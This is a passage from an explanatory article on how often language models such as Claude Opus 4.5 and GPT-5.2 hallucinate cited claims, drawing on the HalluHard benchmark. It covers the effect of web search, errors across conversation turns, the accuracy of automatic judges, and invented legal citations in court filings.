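| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 31.7% | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
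| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% |

Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%. The programming rate in that average is a share of replies, while the other rates are shares of claims. Search greatly reduced the rates for research and medical questions but helped less with law, where GPT-5.2's rate rose slightly. Opus 4.5's programming rate rose by about three percentage points, which could be chance.

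These rates are far higher than those from older tests of long answers. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models can have error rates of about 1% on LongFact, a set of questions on well-documented topics, even without web access. On HalluHard, GPT-5 with reasoning had a rate of 64.8%. Much of the gap probably comes from HalluHard's harder topics, its demand for citations and its rule that a source must support every part of a claim. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the chatbot misinforms people in everyday use.

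Press coverage left out some of these details. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* described Opus 4.5 as producing "incorrect information in nearly a third of all cases". The figure is mostly a share of cited claims, and a claim can fail because its citation gives the wrong page number.

Extra reasoning had mixed effects. In law, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at the highest setting. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44% and 47% at all three settings, but its replies contained more claims at the higher ones. The number of hallucinations in the sample rose from about 547 of 1,184 claims at the lowest setting to about 651 of 1,454 at the highest. The real increase was probably larger, because the sample included at most five claims per reply.

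HalluHard's scoring software extracts only claims that have a citation, so a false statement without one doesn't affect the hallucination rate. It also skips statements that express uncertainty. A model could therefore score well if it cited sources only for the claims it was most likely to get right, even if it made false claims elsewhere in the same reply.

In May 2026, HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* still listed Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with web search as the strongest configurations, with hallucination rates of about 30%, although the paper reported a higher rate of 38.2% for GPT-5.2. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since, so current chatbots may do better.

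#### Errors in later turns

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, since a model takes the whole conversation as input for each new reply. On research questions, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references from a model's first reply reappeared later. GPT-5.2 without reasoning had the highest share, repeating 34 of 166.

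Most of the incorrect references did not reappear, so repetition can explain only part of the rise. The follow-up questions may also have been harder. In law, for instance, they were supposed to focus on particular precedents, cases or principles, which models may know less about than the general topic. Replacing the model's first reply with a corrected one before asking the same follow-up would separate the two explanations.

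Min and colleagues saw a similar pattern within single replies, where later claims were less accurate than earlier ones. They suggest that biographies start with widely published facts, such as nationality and profession, and that early errors lead to later ones. In programming conversations, hallucination rates instead fell with each turn, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the requests narrowing from building a whole program to fixing one function.

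#### Obscure topics and invented ones

Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions to find out when the models decline to answer. For art and research, they used the same question templates to compare invented works with real but little-known ones. They asked for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a painting by Abir Karmakar that a local gallery had shown. They also asked about a real paper with six citations and a paper that does not exist.

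Models often declined to answer the questions about invented works but tended to give wrong answers about the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contain enough about an obscure work to prompt a guess but too little for a correct answer. This fits Ferrando and colleagues' finding that models are more likely to answer when they recognize a name.

### What web search corrects

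The two checks show which errors web search removed. On research questions, Claude Opus 4.5's reference errors fell from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims, and its content errors from 83.9% to 29.5%. These categories overlap, because a claim with a nonexistent source almost always fails the content check too. Subtracting the reference errors from the total leaves the claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them:

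| Model, on research questions | Incorrect or nonexistent source | Real source that doesn't support the claim | All hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

For GPT-5.2, search removed most of the incorrect references but hardly changed the share of claims that misreported a real source. With search, about half of the papers it cited correctly did not support the claim, compared with about a quarter for Opus 4.5.

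Opus 4.5 also cited many more encyclopaedia-style pages, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open directly from search results, so GPT-5.2 may often have described papers without reading their full text. Opus 4.5's lower rate may therefore partly reflect its choice of easier sources, and not only more careful reading.

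PerplexityAI made similar mistakes in 2023. Min and colleagues examined 30 of its unsupported claims and found that 10 contradicted a single Wikipedia sentence in a word, name, date or number. One biography called the baseball player Eric Hacker the International League's Pitcher of the Year, but Wikipedia said Pitcher of the Week. Five other claims were opinions, such as a journalist's praise that the system repeated as fact. Three were annotators' mistakes, and in one case Wikipedia was wrong.

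Search works better when the answer is short and easy to find. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, close to the highest score that SimpleQA's faulty questions allow. OpenAI also reported low hallucination rates for long answers on well-documented topics. Its chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows rates between 0.6% and 5.7% for five models on LongFact and FActScore. The companion chart, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, shows rates between 0.8% and 37.7% for seven models, including those five.

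#### Recent facts and older ones

For recent events, web search has an advantage over retraining. A model with a January 2026 cutoff can't have learned from its training data who became British prime minister in July, but web search can give it a page that names him. Kim, Wang and colleagues found that passages from the wrong period can make answers worse, so the page has to be current.

HalluHard's research questions draw on papers from 2023 or earlier, and its medical questions draw on guidelines from before 2023. Claude Opus 4.5's cutoff is May 2025, so it probably had a chance to train on much of the relevant text. Without search, more than 80% of its cited claims in both subjects still failed, and outdated training data can't explain most of those failures. A model may have learned a paper's title and main idea but not its details, which Fan and colleagues think appear much less often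 online.

GPT-5.2's training data cutoff is 11 months later than GPT-5's, and its hallucination rate without reasoning was 12 percentage points lower on research questions and 20 points lower on medical ones. Facts from those 11 months can't account for much of the improvement, since the questions came from older documents. The newer data might have included more discussion of those documents, but OpenAI could also have improved the model in other ways.

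A model that searches the web therefore has to recall fewer facts, but it also has to read its sources correctly. Fan and colleagues expect that more computing time and better access to full documents will reduce errors in describing sources. They are less hopeful about obscure facts, because new ones keep appearing.

### How often automatic judges are wrong

All of HalluHard's rates depend on a language model's judgement. To test it, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students extract and check the claims in ten research replies, which took about ten hours. They compared the judges' verdicts with the labels the students agreed on:

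| Comparison | Agreement on whether the source is correct | Agreement on whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The verdicts of HalluHard's judge on content differed from the students' for roughly one claim in eight, and SAFE's differed for nearly one in five. In a second check, a person reviewed 100 of the HalluHard judge's verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 94% of those on sources and 86% of those on content. Both checks are small, so the differences between the judges are uncertain.

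The judge made errors in both directions. It rejected a real physics article because the citation gave the last page as 644 and the publisher's record gave it as 645. It also accepted a claim about a trademark ruling that, according to the human reviewer, went beyond what the court had written. SAFE rejected a correct claim about particle physics because the search extracts didn't include the relevant passage.

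The students sometimes disagreed about the standard itself, because one wanted the source to use the claim's specific terms while the other accepted the same idea in different words. Min and colleagues' assumption that it is beyond dispute whether a source supports a claim doesn't fully hold for research papers, even when people do the checking.

Errors of this size matter most when two models have similar scores. Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict on 12% of supported claims and 12% of unsupported ones. Opus 4.5's measured content error rates of 83.9% and 29.5% would correspond to true rates of about 95% and 23%. The benefit of search would still be large, but a difference of two or three points between models could easily come from the judge's errors. The judge runs on GPT-5-mini, so it might also score replies from OpenAI's models differently from others, and neither check tested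 for this.

Min and colleagues reported an error below 2% for their automatic version of FActScore, measured as the difference between a model's estimated overall score and its human-checked score. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims can cancel out in an overall score, so a judge can estimate that score well while misjudging a much larger share of individual claims.

### Invented citations in court

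People have relied on such claims in court filings without checking them. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has since built a public database of court decisions from many countries that deal with material invented by AI, most often false citations.

The database shows that invented citations reach courts even though a lawyer can look up a case before citing it. But it can't show how often chatbots invent them, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have prepared with AI. If a database listed 1,000 cases, the rate would be 1% if people had used AI for 100,000 filings and 0.01% if they had used it for ten million. The count also leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that a lawyer removed before filing.

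A rising count is also hard to interpret. Chatbots may be inventing more citations, but it may also be that more people use chatbots for legal work, judges and opposing lawyers check citations more often, or more courts publish their decisions on the matter. The count could grow every year even if each new model made fewer errors. To estimate a rate, researchers could check every citation in a random sample of filings and find out which filers had used a chatbot. That rate would still be lower than the rate at which chatbots make errors, because lawyers catch some of them before filing.
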